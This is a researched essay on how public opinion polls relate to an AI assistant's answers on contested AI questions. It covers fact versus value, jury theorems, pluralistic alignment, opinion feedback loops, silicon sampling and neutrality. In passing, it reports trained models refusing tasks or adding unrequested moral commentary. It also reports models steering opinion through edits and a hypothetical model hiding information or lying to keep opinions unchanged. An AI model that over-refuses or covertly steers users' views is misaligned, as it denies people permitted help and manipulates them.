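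Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) gives the opposite impression. The Rainey Center, an American policy organization that wants more data centres built, polled 1,008 registered voters. It told them that modern data centres recycle water much as car washes do and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years. Afterwards, 33% said they were more supportive of data centres and 13% said they were less supportive. The Rainey Center concludes that opposition rests on misinformation and "collapses when voters hear the truth".

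The result does not support this. More than half of the voters did not say they had become more or less supportive. Those who did had heard one favourable claim and no unfavourable ones, such as how much water evaporates during cooling or how much electricity data centres use. There was also no control group, and people who already liked data centres could have chosen "more supportive" to express that view. A fairer test would randomly assign voters to receive favourable facts, unfavourable facts, both or neither, and then ask them all the same question. The answers from the group that received both would come closest to informed opinion.

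Outside experiments, people who have heard more about data centres tend to like them less. In January 2026, Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* compared Americans by how much they had heard about data centres. Among those who had heard a lot, 67% said data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Those who had heard a lot were also more negative about the other four effects in the survey, which included local jobs and tax revenue. Again, this doesn't show that knowledge causes opposition. People may hear a lot about data centres because a company plans to build one nearby, and some of what they hear is wrong, such as the claim that each prompt uses a bottle of water.

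Loakman and Lin conclude by calling for the public to become better informed about AI and for practitioners to engage more with people outside the industry. Better information may be worth having for its own sake, but their data give little reason to expect it to make the public more favourable to AI. About 30% of their public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and these people's answers did not differ significantly from those of the other public respondents.

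Being informed about AI is therefore not the same as being in favour of it, and anyone who claims that a model is more optimistic than the public because it knows more has to show this for each question. For example, a model that followed the experts in the Pew study would be more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on the country and more pessimistic about jobs for truck drivers, and it would give about the same answer on regulation. If a model is more favourable to AI than the public on all three, it differs from the experts too, and their knowledge cannot explain its optimism.

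## What if the question is about values?

Experts may be able to say whether AI will replace truck drivers, but not how much a driver's job should count against cheaper deliveries. The first is an empirical question, because its answer depends on how the world is or will be. The second is a normative question, about what is good, fair or acceptable, or what people ought to do. A question is at least partly normative if two people who agreed on every fact, including facts about the future, could still reasonably disagree about the answer. Reasonable disagreement doesn't make the question a matter of taste, since many philosophers think that some answers to normative questions are right and others wrong.

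Most poll questions about AI mix questions of fact and value. Pollsters want to know whether people welcome the technology and what governments should do about it, and both depend on what AI will do and how much its effects matter. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) give the example of a parliament voting on whether to spend more on health, where the right decision depends on normative as well as empirical facts.

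| Poll question | What depends on facts | What depends on values |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers? | All of it | Nothing |
| Will AI have a positive effect on the country? | Its effects on work, health, prices and so on | Which effects are good, and how good |
| Should regulation put safety ahead of innovation? | How much risk the rules would remove, and at what cost | How much risk is worth accepting |
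| Is it wrong to have an AI write a friend's eulogy? | Little, once everyone knows who wrote what | Nearly all of it |

People's answers also mix values with expectations. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) describe a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, and this preference was strongest among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable. People's views on what governments should do therefore seem to depend partly on what they expect AI to do. Well-educated, well-paid people in managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did, but the comparison doesn't show whether they expected less harm or minded it less.

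### Is AI developing too fast?

In the AP-NORC poll that Labow reported, 64% of US adults said that AI is developing too fast. The poll recorded only their answers, but to reach one, a person has to forecast how the effects of the present pace will differ from those of a slower one, weigh the gains against the harms, and decide who should bear the risk.

Suppose Anna and Ben both expect the present pace to bring gains that a slower one would not, such as earlier medical treatments, and both score these gains as 10 points. They also agree that the present pace adds a 5% chance of a serious harm, such as ten years of mass unemployment. Anna scores this harm as 100 points and Ben as 400. Multiplying the chance of the harm by its score gives the expected harm:

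$$\text{Anna: } 0.05 \times 100 = 5 < 10 \qquad\qquad \text{Ben: } 0.05 \times 400 = 20 > 10$$

Anna concludes that the pace is acceptable, and Ben that it is too fast. They agree on every fact, and both have done the arithmetic correctly. For anyone who reasons this way, with p as the chance of the harm, H as its score and G as the score of the gains, the pace is too fast if

$$pH > G, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{H}{G} > \frac{1}{p}$$

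At 5%, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20. Anna thinks the harm would be 10 times as bad as the gains are good, and Ben thinks it would be 40 times as bad, so they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

Two more people show how little we can learn from the final answer. Carla thinks the harm is only 1% likely but considers it far worse than Ben does. David agrees with Anna about the chance and size of the harm, but he expects the gains to go mostly to people who own or use AI and the harm to fall on people who lose their jobs. He thinks a risk should count three times as much when the people exposed to it get little in return.

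| | Chance of harm | Score of harm | Expected harm | Gains | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 100 | 5 | 10 | Not too fast |
| Ben | 5% | 400 | 20 | 10 | Too fast |
| Carla | 1% | 2,000 | 20 | 10 | Too fast |
| David | 5% | 100 × 3 | 15 | 10 | Too fast |

A poll would count Ben, Carla and David as agreeing, although each has a different reason. More research on AI could change the 5% figure, but it could not show whether the harm should score 100 or 400. Research on unemployment might bring Anna and Ben closer together, because people who have never lost a job may misjudge what it is like. People can also rationally refuse to multiply at all, as some do because they hold that no one may impose a serious risk on others without their consent, however large the gain.

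If a model answers that the pace is about right, it may estimate a lower chance of harm than most of the public would, or give the harm less weight. Only the lower estimate could be a factual error. To find out which, a researcher has to ask the model separately how likely the harm is and how much it matters.

Some polls come closer to measuring how people weigh competing values. According to Ortutay and Sanders, about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. But respondents could call all four important, so their answers do not show what they would give up. In *What does the public think about AI?*, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) made people in the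 UK choose, with the trade-off stated. 43% put responsible development first even if countries such as China took the lead, and 39% preferred to stay at the technological frontier.

Researchers' answers about AI are mixed in the same way. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports a summer 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). This is consistent with the 2023 survey in which researchers' median estimate for such a catastrophe was 5%, because someone can put the chance at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Their worries also varied with their forecasts. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5% of those who thought artificial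 general intelligence inevitable, compared with 1% of those who did not.

### What does a majority prove?

If 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, is that evidence that it is? The best-known reason to think so is a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. If each person is more likely than not to choose the correct answer, and people's votes are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single member. As the group grows, that probability approaches 100%.

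With three people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648$$

The effect becomes dramatic in large groups, in either direction:

| Chance that each person is right | 3 people | 101 people | 10,001 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 98% | almost 100% |
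| 51% | 51.5% | 58% | 98% |
| 49% | 48.5% | 42% | 2% |

If each person is even slightly more likely to be wrong than right, a large majority is almost certainly wrong. We cannot tell from the poll which row applies. Under the theorem's assumptions, we would expect a result of 64% if "too fast" were correct and each person had a 64% chance of being right, or if "too fast" were incorrect and each person had a 36% chance of being right.

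For a factual question, we could estimate people's reliability from similar questions with known answers, as in the poll about how chatbots work. Value questions don't have known answers to check against. To find out whether people are usually right about acceptable risk, a researcher would first have to decide which risks are acceptable, which is the question the majority's opinion was supposed to settle.

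Independence fails for both kinds of question. People's errors can coincide even if they never talk to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that even in a secret vote, people have often seen the same evidence and learned the same ways of thinking. If 10,001 people all took their view of AI from one commentator who is right 60% of the time, the majority would also be right only 60% of the time. Real publics are less uniform, but millions of people have seen the same films and headlines about AI. Discussion makes their views more alike, though it may also make each person more reliable.

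The theorem also assumes that people vote for what they believe is correct, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. If people like him answer according to their own interests, the majority answer shows what would suit most people, which is worth knowing but is a different question from what would be right.

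The theorem also applies only if the question has a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. Critics doubt that moral and political questions have one. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that the answer need not be a timeless moral truth, and that it could be correct by norms a society had already settled on. They consider vague questions a bigger problem in practice. "Too fast" could mean too fast for me, for my country or for humanity, and people who interpret it differently are voting on different questions.

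*Metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy* argues that if moral truths were the same everywhere and majorities reliably found them, democracies should reach similar decisions, yet they have reached opposite ones on issues such as euthanasia and same-sex marriage. Lundgren and Tallberg found smaller differences on AI. The preference for safety over innovation was strong in Germany, the UK and the US, modest in India and not statistically significant in China. The right balance may vary with a country's wealth and circumstances. If it doesn't, majorities in at least some countries are wrong about it.

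The public does have an advantage on part of the question. The American philosopher John Dewey argued that even if experts know best how to solve a society's problems, they need ordinary people to tell them where the problems lie. People who might lose their jobs to AI know better than an engineer what that loss would mean to them, so their answers are better evidence of how much the harm should count than of how likely it is.

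### The right to decide and being right

A public can have the right to decide a question and still decide it wrongly. Suppose a country votes to limit the computing power that companies may use to train AI, and the limit turns out to be pointless. Companies still had to obey it, but no one had to believe it was wise. If a user asks a model about the limit, the vote settles whether it is binding but not whether it is a good idea.

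Political philosophers have offered reasons why a mistaken decision can bind people. On Christiano's view, as Ten describes it in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, democratic procedures publicly treat citizens as equals, so citizens have a duty to obey even an unjust decision, provided it does not violate that equality. Estlund observes that theorists of democracy have mostly based a decision's legitimacy on the procedure rather than the quality of the outcome, although he thinks this contrast deserves questioning. On any of these views, an opinion poll has much less authority than a vote, because it decides nothing and respondents may have had no reason to think about the issue before being asked.

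Some views of democracy and morality give public judgment a larger role. If a policy is justified partly because the people who live under it had an equal say, then a policy that most of them reject lacks part of its justification, however good its effects. This idea is most plausible for David's question of who should bear the risk. A surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation that would clearly help. Similarly, whether it is acceptable to expose people to a risk from AI may depend partly on whether they are willing to accept it.

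Two relativist views would make good polls direct evidence about what ought to be done. Moral conventionalism holds that the right policy is the one recommended by a community's prevailing norms. Moral majoritarianism holds that it is the one that is right from the majority's point of view, within limits that protect minorities. If either is true, a model that calls the pace of AI development acceptable when most people think it is too fast needs a defence, such as evidence that the majority has a fact wrong or that slowing down would violate someone's rights.

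This argument has merit, but it doesn't make the majority's answer correct. It concerns which policies are justified, so it gives no reason to defer to the public about what AI will do. Conventionalism requires broad agreement on norms, and 64% on a single question falls well short of that, especially if some respondents made up their answers on the spot. Relativists also have trouble explaining how a society that approved of slavery could have been wrong. Lundgren and Tallberg make the more modest argument that people are more likely to trust and comply with rules that match their preferences. That is a good reason for a government to consult polls, whether or not the majority is right.

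### Who should control training data?

Should AI companies need permission to train their models on people's writing and pictures? The answer depends partly on facts, such as what the law now allows, whether training reduces creators' income, and how much worse models would be without the material. Someone who knew all of this would still have to decide how much control creators should have over published work, and how to weigh their claims against the benefits of better models. A permission rule also requires the company to ask first, whereas an opt-out rule leaves creators to find out about the training and object.

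The UCL team put this question to AI researchers and compared the results with a UK opinion poll. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reported that 25% of researchers in industry, compared with 20% of the UK public, would let companies train on any publicly available material, and called this difference perhaps unsurprising. But a quarter of the public had answered "don't know", compared with only 5% of the researchers. If we leave those people out, most of the differences disappear:

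| | Industry researchers | University researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with explicit permission | 43% | 47% | 37% |
| The same, without "don't know" | 45% | 49% | 49% |
| Any publicly available material | 25% | not given | 20% |
| The same, without "don't know" | 26% | not given | 27% |

The adjustment assumes that researchers in industry and in universities were equally likely to answer "don't know". O'Donovan and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two groups of researchers. The comparison with the public is rougher, because the researchers worked in 92 countries and only about 5% of those invited completed the survey. Loakman and Lin found a much wider gap between practitioners and the public on training without consent, in a smaller and mostly European survey.

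Responses to a public consultation can also give a misleading picture of public opinion. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* reports that 88% of roughly 10,000 responses to a UK consultation wanted companies to get explicit permission, and that only 3% supported the government's preferred plan. The UK government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence* says that most responses reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries, and that many repeated or built on template letters. The 88% figure shows how strongly creators feel, but a researcher who used it as a baseline for the public would greatly overstate how far a permissive model was from public opinion.

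Suppose a model answers that companies should be free to train on anything public. No fact about AI refutes this, and a quarter of the researchers agree. But the model has taken a side on a question of value, and that side would save its developer money. A model that said companies must get explicit permission would also be taking a side, but without that conflict of interest. Either model would be making a factual error if it told an illustrator that everyone who understands AI agrees with it, because the researchers are divided.

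### What can a model fairly say?

When a question involves both facts and values, a model can answer the factual part, explain what people still disagree about once they have the facts, and show how the conclusion depends on how much weight each value gets. For example, if a user asks whether AI is developing too fast, the model can give the range of expert estimates for the main risks and describe the possible downsides of a slowdown. It can then explain that people disagree about how much risk the gains are worth, and about whether anyone may impose that risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

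If the user wants a conclusion, the model can give a conditional one. For example, if a harm has a 5% chance, the pace is too fast for anyone who thinks the harm would be more than 20 times as bad as the gains are good. A user who thinks it would be 40 times as bad gets a definite answer, and can see which assumption produced it and change that assumption. The answer is still not neutral in every sense, because the model chooses which harms to mention and whose estimates to quote. The model also doesn't need to present two sides of every value question, such as whether it is wrong to use AI to cheat pensioners out of their savings.

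A multiple-choice survey would record none of this, only the conclusion. A researcher could instead give the model Anna's probabilities and scores, ask what follows about the pace of AI, and then do the same with Ben's. A model that answers "not too fast" for Anna and "too fast" for Ben is using the scores the researcher supplied. If it answers "not too fast" both times, it may be replacing Ben's scores with its own, or it may be bad at arithmetic. To find out which, the researcher can repeat the test with the same numbers and a different subject, such as the approval of a new drug.

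## Should an assistant mirror any population?

When a question has no agreed answer, a developer might decide that an assistant should mirror a population, either by giving answers in the proportions in which people hold them or by giving the majority answer. If assistants should mirror the public, then a gap between a model's answers and a good poll is a fault in the model.

### The case for mirroring

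More than a billion people use AI, and a handful of companies decide how the most popular assistants answer them. Nobody elected these companies, and the people who shape their models are not a cross-section of any public. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023) examines a model from Anthropic, its authors' employer, that had learned mostly from English text and from the ratings of North Americans. Any assistant that answers a question of value will reflect somebody's values. Mirroring the public would take the choice of values away from the company and its raters and give every member of the public an equal share in it.

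Mirroring might also protect public debate by keeping minority views in circulation. Readers who dislike one newspaper's views can buy another paper, but the main assistants may all express the same ones. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal et al., 2026) found that models from different developers expressed largely similar opinions on contested topics, possibly because they had learned from much the same internet text. According to *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024), training on human feedback adds to the problem because it usually aims at an average preference and so treats disagreement as noise.

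These arguments are strongest for questions of value and weak for questions of fact. An assistant that mirrored US adults would incorrectly tell 45% of its users that chatbots look up their answers in a database.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways to serve people who disagree, and mirroring is only one of them. The three lead to different answers when an assistant is asked whether AI is developing too fast.

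| Aim | What the model does | Its reply on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents the range of reasonable answers | Explains why some people want a slowdown and others don't |
| Steerable pluralism | Adopts a view on request | Argues for a slowdown if the user asks for that argument |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a population does | Says "too fast" to 64 users in 100 |

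Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of policies that a public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. By the popularity criterion alone, the database misconception would count as reasonable, so the developer first has to check whether the question has a correct answer. Otherwise the model may create false balance, presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could state how much support each answer has, though they note that the models of 2024 were bad at this.

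Steerable pluralism suits a user who wants help writing a speech or understanding an opponent. The developer still has to decide which views the model may adopt. A model that adopts the view of a whole group may also produce a stereotype.

Distributional pluralism is mirroring by proportion. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the aim as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

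Here P<sub>M</sub> is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and P<sub>H</sub> is the share of people in population g who give that answer. Someone has to choose g before the formula can be used.

Researchers have worked much more on steering models and matching populations than on presenting a range of views, which is called Overton pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by aim and by the population they used, and only 4 of the 38 resulting entries concerned Overton pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views. An earlier system needed a group of models, each representing a community, and another model to summarize their outputs.

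### What 100 users would hear

We can simplify AP-NORC's question to whether AI is developing too fast, yes or no, with 64% of the public saying yes. An assistant could mirror the public by saying yes with a probability of 0.64, or by always giving the majority answer.

| | Users told yes | Users told no | Users who hear their own view | Representativeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 64 | 36 | 54 | 1.00 |
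| Majority answer | 100 | 0 | 64 | 0.64 |

The 54 comes from 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, the chance that a user and the assistant both say yes or both say no.

Sampling gets a perfect score, but chance decides what each user hears. Two users who ask the same question, or one user who asks it in two separate conversations, get opposite answers 2 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 46% of the time. Nothing in the reply shows that the assistant tells other people the opposite. A newspaper also gives its readers only one view, but they usually know the paper's line and chose it. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is undesirable in some uses, such as customer support.

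Giving everyone the majority answer is at least consistent, but it hides the view of 36% of the public. It also brings back the uniformity that mirroring was supposed to prevent.

Neither policy gives any user a fair account of the disagreement. An assistant could instead tell all 100 users that about two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast, and explain why the rest do not. It would then be reporting public opinion without adopting it, and its answer could be judged on accuracy, like any other factual answer.

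### Which population?

Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population would be for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, but do not answer. A developer could choose the people of one country or the world, the assistant's users, or the people AI affects.

Durmus and colleagues compared the answers of Anthropic's model with those of people in many countries, using GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but sometimes differed widely even from Americans' answers. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

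The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. Its answers became more like those of people in that country, but sometimes relied on stereotypes. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model called sex between unmarried adults "morally unacceptable" 73.9% of the time, while about 31% of real Russians did. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of speakers of those languages. Durmus and colleagues do not say how closely a model should represent any country, and Anthropic has long since replaced the model they tested.

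Sorensen and colleagues used questions from the same dataset to test several models before and after their developers trained them to be assistants. On their measure, where 0 means that two sets of answers match, Google's Gemma was 0.36 from the US public before this training and 0.52 after it. The US and Japanese publics were 0.26 apart. Developers who wanted to mirror a country would therefore have to reverse one effect of their usual training.

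Attitudes to AI differ a great deal around the world. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports a 32-country survey in which people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Overall, almost as many people said that AI makes them excited as said that it makes them nervous, and many said both. An assistant that expressed only excitement to one user and only nervousness to the next would misrepresent the people who feel both.

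A world average also depends on how it weights people, and no survey can show which weighting is fairer. Suppose one country has a billion inhabitants, 70% of them excited about AI, and another has 100 million, 30% of them excited. The average is 50% if the countries count equally and 66% (730 million of 1.1 billion people) if every person does. The first method gives someone in the small country ten times the weight of someone in the large one, while under the second the large country nearly determines the result.

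An assistant could mirror its users, since they are the people it serves. But users tend to like AI more than other people do, as Enock and Margetts found in Britain, so the assistant would be more favourable to AI than the public is. There is a good argument for counting everyone affected by AI, because people who never use a chatbot may still lose a job to AI or live next to a data centre. However, no pollster has a list of those people. Who belongs on it depends on what AI will do, which is part of what people disagree about, and it may include people who are not yet born.

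Whichever population a developer chooses, its views may change. Ipsos found that attitudes to AI moved suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, and have not shifted much since. A developer who matched a model to the 2022 results would soon have had to match it again. AI has changed greatly since 2023 even though attitudes have not, so an assistant that mirrored the public would keep repeating opinions that many people may have formed about much weaker systems.

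Matching a whole population can also hide large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with an invented example of two groups of equal size.

| Share choosing answer A | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model, answering for each group | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The model matches the population exactly while misrepresenting each group by 60 points. Comparing the model with each group separately would reveal these errors, but polls include few members of small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people includes only about 20 of its members. The margin of error for a result near 50% is then about 22 points either way, so a developer would know little about which views the model should copy.

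### When assistants influence the opinions they copy

Assistants affect what people think, so an assistant that mirrored the public would not just be copying opinions people had already formed. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, conversations with chatbots shifted people's views on policy proposals. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models can change what people appear to think even when only editing a text.

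Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine models social media posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, none of them AI. They told the models to write or improve a post while preserving the original meaning, and used text classifiers to score how strongly each version favoured one side. The edited posts leaned in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The lean often matched the opinion a model gave when asked directly, but the correlation was only 0.41. On atheism, the lean was opposite to the stated opinion, so an opinion survey would not have predicted it.

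To find out what such edits could do to a whole society, the researchers used a mathematical model of a social network. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At each step, people form a new opinion from the one they started with and from their neighbours' posts, which an AI system has edited. If everyone starts with the same opinion, the model reduces to

$$x_{\text{new}} = \lambda x_{\text{start}} + (1-\lambda)\,y, \qquad y = m x + (1-m)\,\nu$$

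Here x is people's current opinion and y is the opinion in the edited posts. The stubbornness λ is the weight people give to their starting opinion, m is how much of the original opinion survives editing, and ν is the opinion the AI pulls every post towards.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with λ = 0.2, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. The first edit turns 0.5 into 0.53, and people who read the edited posts move to 0.524. The AI then edits posts that already express 0.524, and the cycle repeats until opinion settles at 0.586. The total shift is almost three times as large as the shift from the first edit, and the gap between the AI and the public has fallen from 0.30 to 0.21. A researcher who compared the model with polls would conclude that it had become more representative, although only the public had changed.

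Suppose a developer in the same example tries to mirror the public by resetting ν after every poll. If the developer matches the poll exactly, the edits no longer push the public in either direction. But if training always leaves the AI 0.3 above the latest poll, opinion settles at 0.62, further from where it started than with no resetting. Mirroring amplifies this small, persistent error because each poll includes the AI's earlier influence, which the developer then copies back into the AI.

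Real networks are more complicated, and no one has measured such a loop in public opinion about AI. Simulations suggest that the loop could also reduce the variety of people's views. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), simulated people began with divided beliefs taken from a Reddit forum and interacted with a model that learned their beliefs and repeated them back. After 200 rounds of interaction, their beliefs were extremely concentrated.

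If people choose among several assistants, the assistants may instead diverge politically. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, draw on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. To test what happens when each model learns from its own users, they trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience. The two then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model. In every run, the model with the mostly Democratic audience gave the more Democratic answers on average.

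This was a stress test on fairly small models, and the researchers deliberately made the audiences more one-sided than they are likely to be in reality. In a further experiment, two versions of a very small model disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, but on 3.8% when both learned from the whole population. A developer who mirrors users may therefore help to divide the public. Pooling everyone's feedback could be a remedy, but it makes the models similar again, which brings back the worry about uniformity.

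### When mirroring is the right standard

Sometimes a model's purpose is to behave like a population. Social scientists use language models to simulate survey respondents, a method called silicon sampling, for instance to try out a questionnaire before paying real people to answer it. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* that these researchers need a model to reproduce people's prejudices and mistakes. In a test of a leaflet that explains how chatbots work, about 45% of the simulated readers should start out with the false belief about the database, because the simulation could not show whether the leaflet helps if everyone already knew the truth.

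Training that makes a model a better assistant can make it a worse tool for simulating people's views. Lyman and colleagues compared six open models with and without this training. They expected the trained versions to be better at following instructions and playing a specified person, but also to refuse some tasks or add moral commentary. They expected the base models, which lack the training, to stay closer to the variety of human views but be harder to direct. Neither kind was better for every purpose, and Lyman and colleagues advise researchers to test a model on their own task first.

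Silicon sampling has had mixed results. Lyman and colleagues cite a project in which GPT-4's simulated samples closely tracked human results across 476 experimental treatments, with a correlation of 0.85. But a simulation can match the public's totals on every question and still not resemble the public. Suppose half the public supports strict AI regulation, and the same half supports a pause on new data centres. A model that decides each answer separately can match both 50% totals, but half of its simulated people will support one policy and oppose the other, which no real person does.

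*Beyond Marginal Distributions* reports an error of this kind in Phi-3-mini. The researchers had the model answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey on behalf of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They either described the group in the prompt or used a version of the model trained further on Reddit posts from that group. The extra training brought answers to single questions closer to the real ones, but it did not improve the match on a second test. This test compared how answers to different questions were correlated across the groups in the model's output and in the real survey. A perfect match between the two patterns would have a correlation of 1, and two random halves of the human data reached 0.999. The prompted model reached only 0.16, and the versions with extra training reached 0.09.

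Phi-3-mini is small, so larger models may do better. But the problem also applies to an assistant that mirrors a population by sampling from its views. If it drew its answer to each question independently, a user who asked about regulation and then about data centres could hear a combination of views that hardly anyone holds.

### Fair principles and public consent

Mirroring lets one group's present opinions decide what an assistant says. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that developers should look instead for principles that people with different values could all accept as fair. Even if someone discovered the true moral theory, reasonable people would still disagree with it, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on them. Gabriel considers three ways of finding fair principles:

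- An overlapping consensus is a set of principles that people accept for different reasons. Human rights may be an example, since some people defend them on religious grounds and others as a way to reduce harm.
- The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls. People choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society, so they can't favour themselves.
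- Social choice combines people's actual views, for example by voting after public discussion.

Gabriel argues against aligning AI with whatever a particular society believes. A harmful practice can have wide support, and people in the past accepted serious injustices that we now condemn. Since we may be making similar mistakes, Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to "the morality of the present moment".

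There may not even be a majority view to copy. Imagine three equally large groups that rank a ban on some AI system, a licence for it and no rules at all:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban | Licence | No rules |
| 2 | Licence | No rules | Ban |
| 3 | No rules | Ban | Licence |

Two of the three groups prefer a ban to a licence, two prefer a licence to no rules, and two prefer no rules to a ban. Whatever the assistant recommends, most people would prefer another option. Condorcet discovered this problem too, and later theorists proved that every method of combining people's rankings has some defect of this sort.

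The veil of ignorance gives a clearer result for the pace of AI. Someone who didn't know whether they would be a hopeful engineer or a worried truck driver would have little reason to choose an assistant that presents only the engineer's view or only the driver's. An assistant that explains both views fairly would be acceptable in either position.

An obvious objection is that no one has actually agreed to the principles people would supposedly choose behind the veil. A philosopher or a company decides what those principles are, so power stays with the unelected experts whom mirroring was meant to restrain. Existing statements of AI ethics support this suspicion. In a review of 84 of them that Gabriel cites, the largest share came from companies and private industry, and regions such as Africa and South America were underrepresented. Gabriel accepts much of the objection and says that voting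 and public discussion can give principles a legitimacy that good arguments alone cannot.

The need for consent is a good reason to involve the public, but people can help choose an assistant's rules without having it repeat their opinions, just as citizens can agree on how courts should work without voting on each verdict. The 1,545 participants in Meta and Stanford's forum discussed how chatbots should behave, which is much closer to giving consent than answering a poll about AI is. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still want an assistant to explain the other side, and AP-NORC's 64% figure does not measure how many people want that.

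## What does neutrality ask of an assistant?

People who disagree about AI might still want an assistant that favours none of them. Developers, researchers and the US government all ask for something like this, and usually call it neutrality. But the word has several senses, and an assistant can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

### Aim, procedure and effect

John Rawls, the philosopher behind the veil of ignorance, distinguished three kinds of neutrality. He was writing about governments, but the distinction also works for assistants:

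- Neutrality of aim means that the developer does not set out to promote one side.
- Neutrality of procedure means that the assistant applies the same rules to every side, such as the same standard of evidence and the same willingness to help write a speech.
- Neutrality of effect means that the assistant's influence does not leave one side stronger than before.

A developer with neutral aims can build an assistant that treats the sides differently, for instance if most of the people who rated its answers worked in the technology industry. And an assistant that treats the sides equally can still help one of them. Suppose 1,000 people discuss AI regulation with an assistant, 600 in favour of strict rules and 400 against. It gives each person the best arguments for the other side, and 10% of each group change their minds. Then 60 people stop supporting strict rules and 40 start, so support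 falls from 600 to 580. To keep support at 600, the assistant would have to persuade 10% of the opponents but only 6.7% of the supporters, perhaps by giving the supporters weaker arguments.

*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) reports that Rawls thought no one could achieve all three kinds of neutrality at once. He considered neutrality of effect impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably influence which ideas flourish.

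Neutrality of effect may not be worth aiming for. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) discusses an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several language models made people more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. A developer could remove this effect by training a model until conversations with it no longer changed voting intentions. But people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and this training would penalize those changes too. The resulting model might hide important information, or lie, to keep people's opinions unchanged. Stray concludes that the shift towards Biden is not in itself evidence of bias. Whether the models were biased depends on whether they persuaded people with better arguments or by leaving something out.

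### Eight substitutes for full neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue, partly on philosophical grounds, that no assistant can be completely neutral. The ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. The political centre is also a position rather than neutral ground. Silence favours whichever side is already stronger. If a country has no rules on advanced AI, for example, an assistant that refuses to discuss such rules helps the people who don't want any.

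Their remaining arguments are technical. A model's training text and the people who rate its answers have leanings. A model's word choice is also partly random, so even a model that was neutral on average could favour one side in a particular reply.

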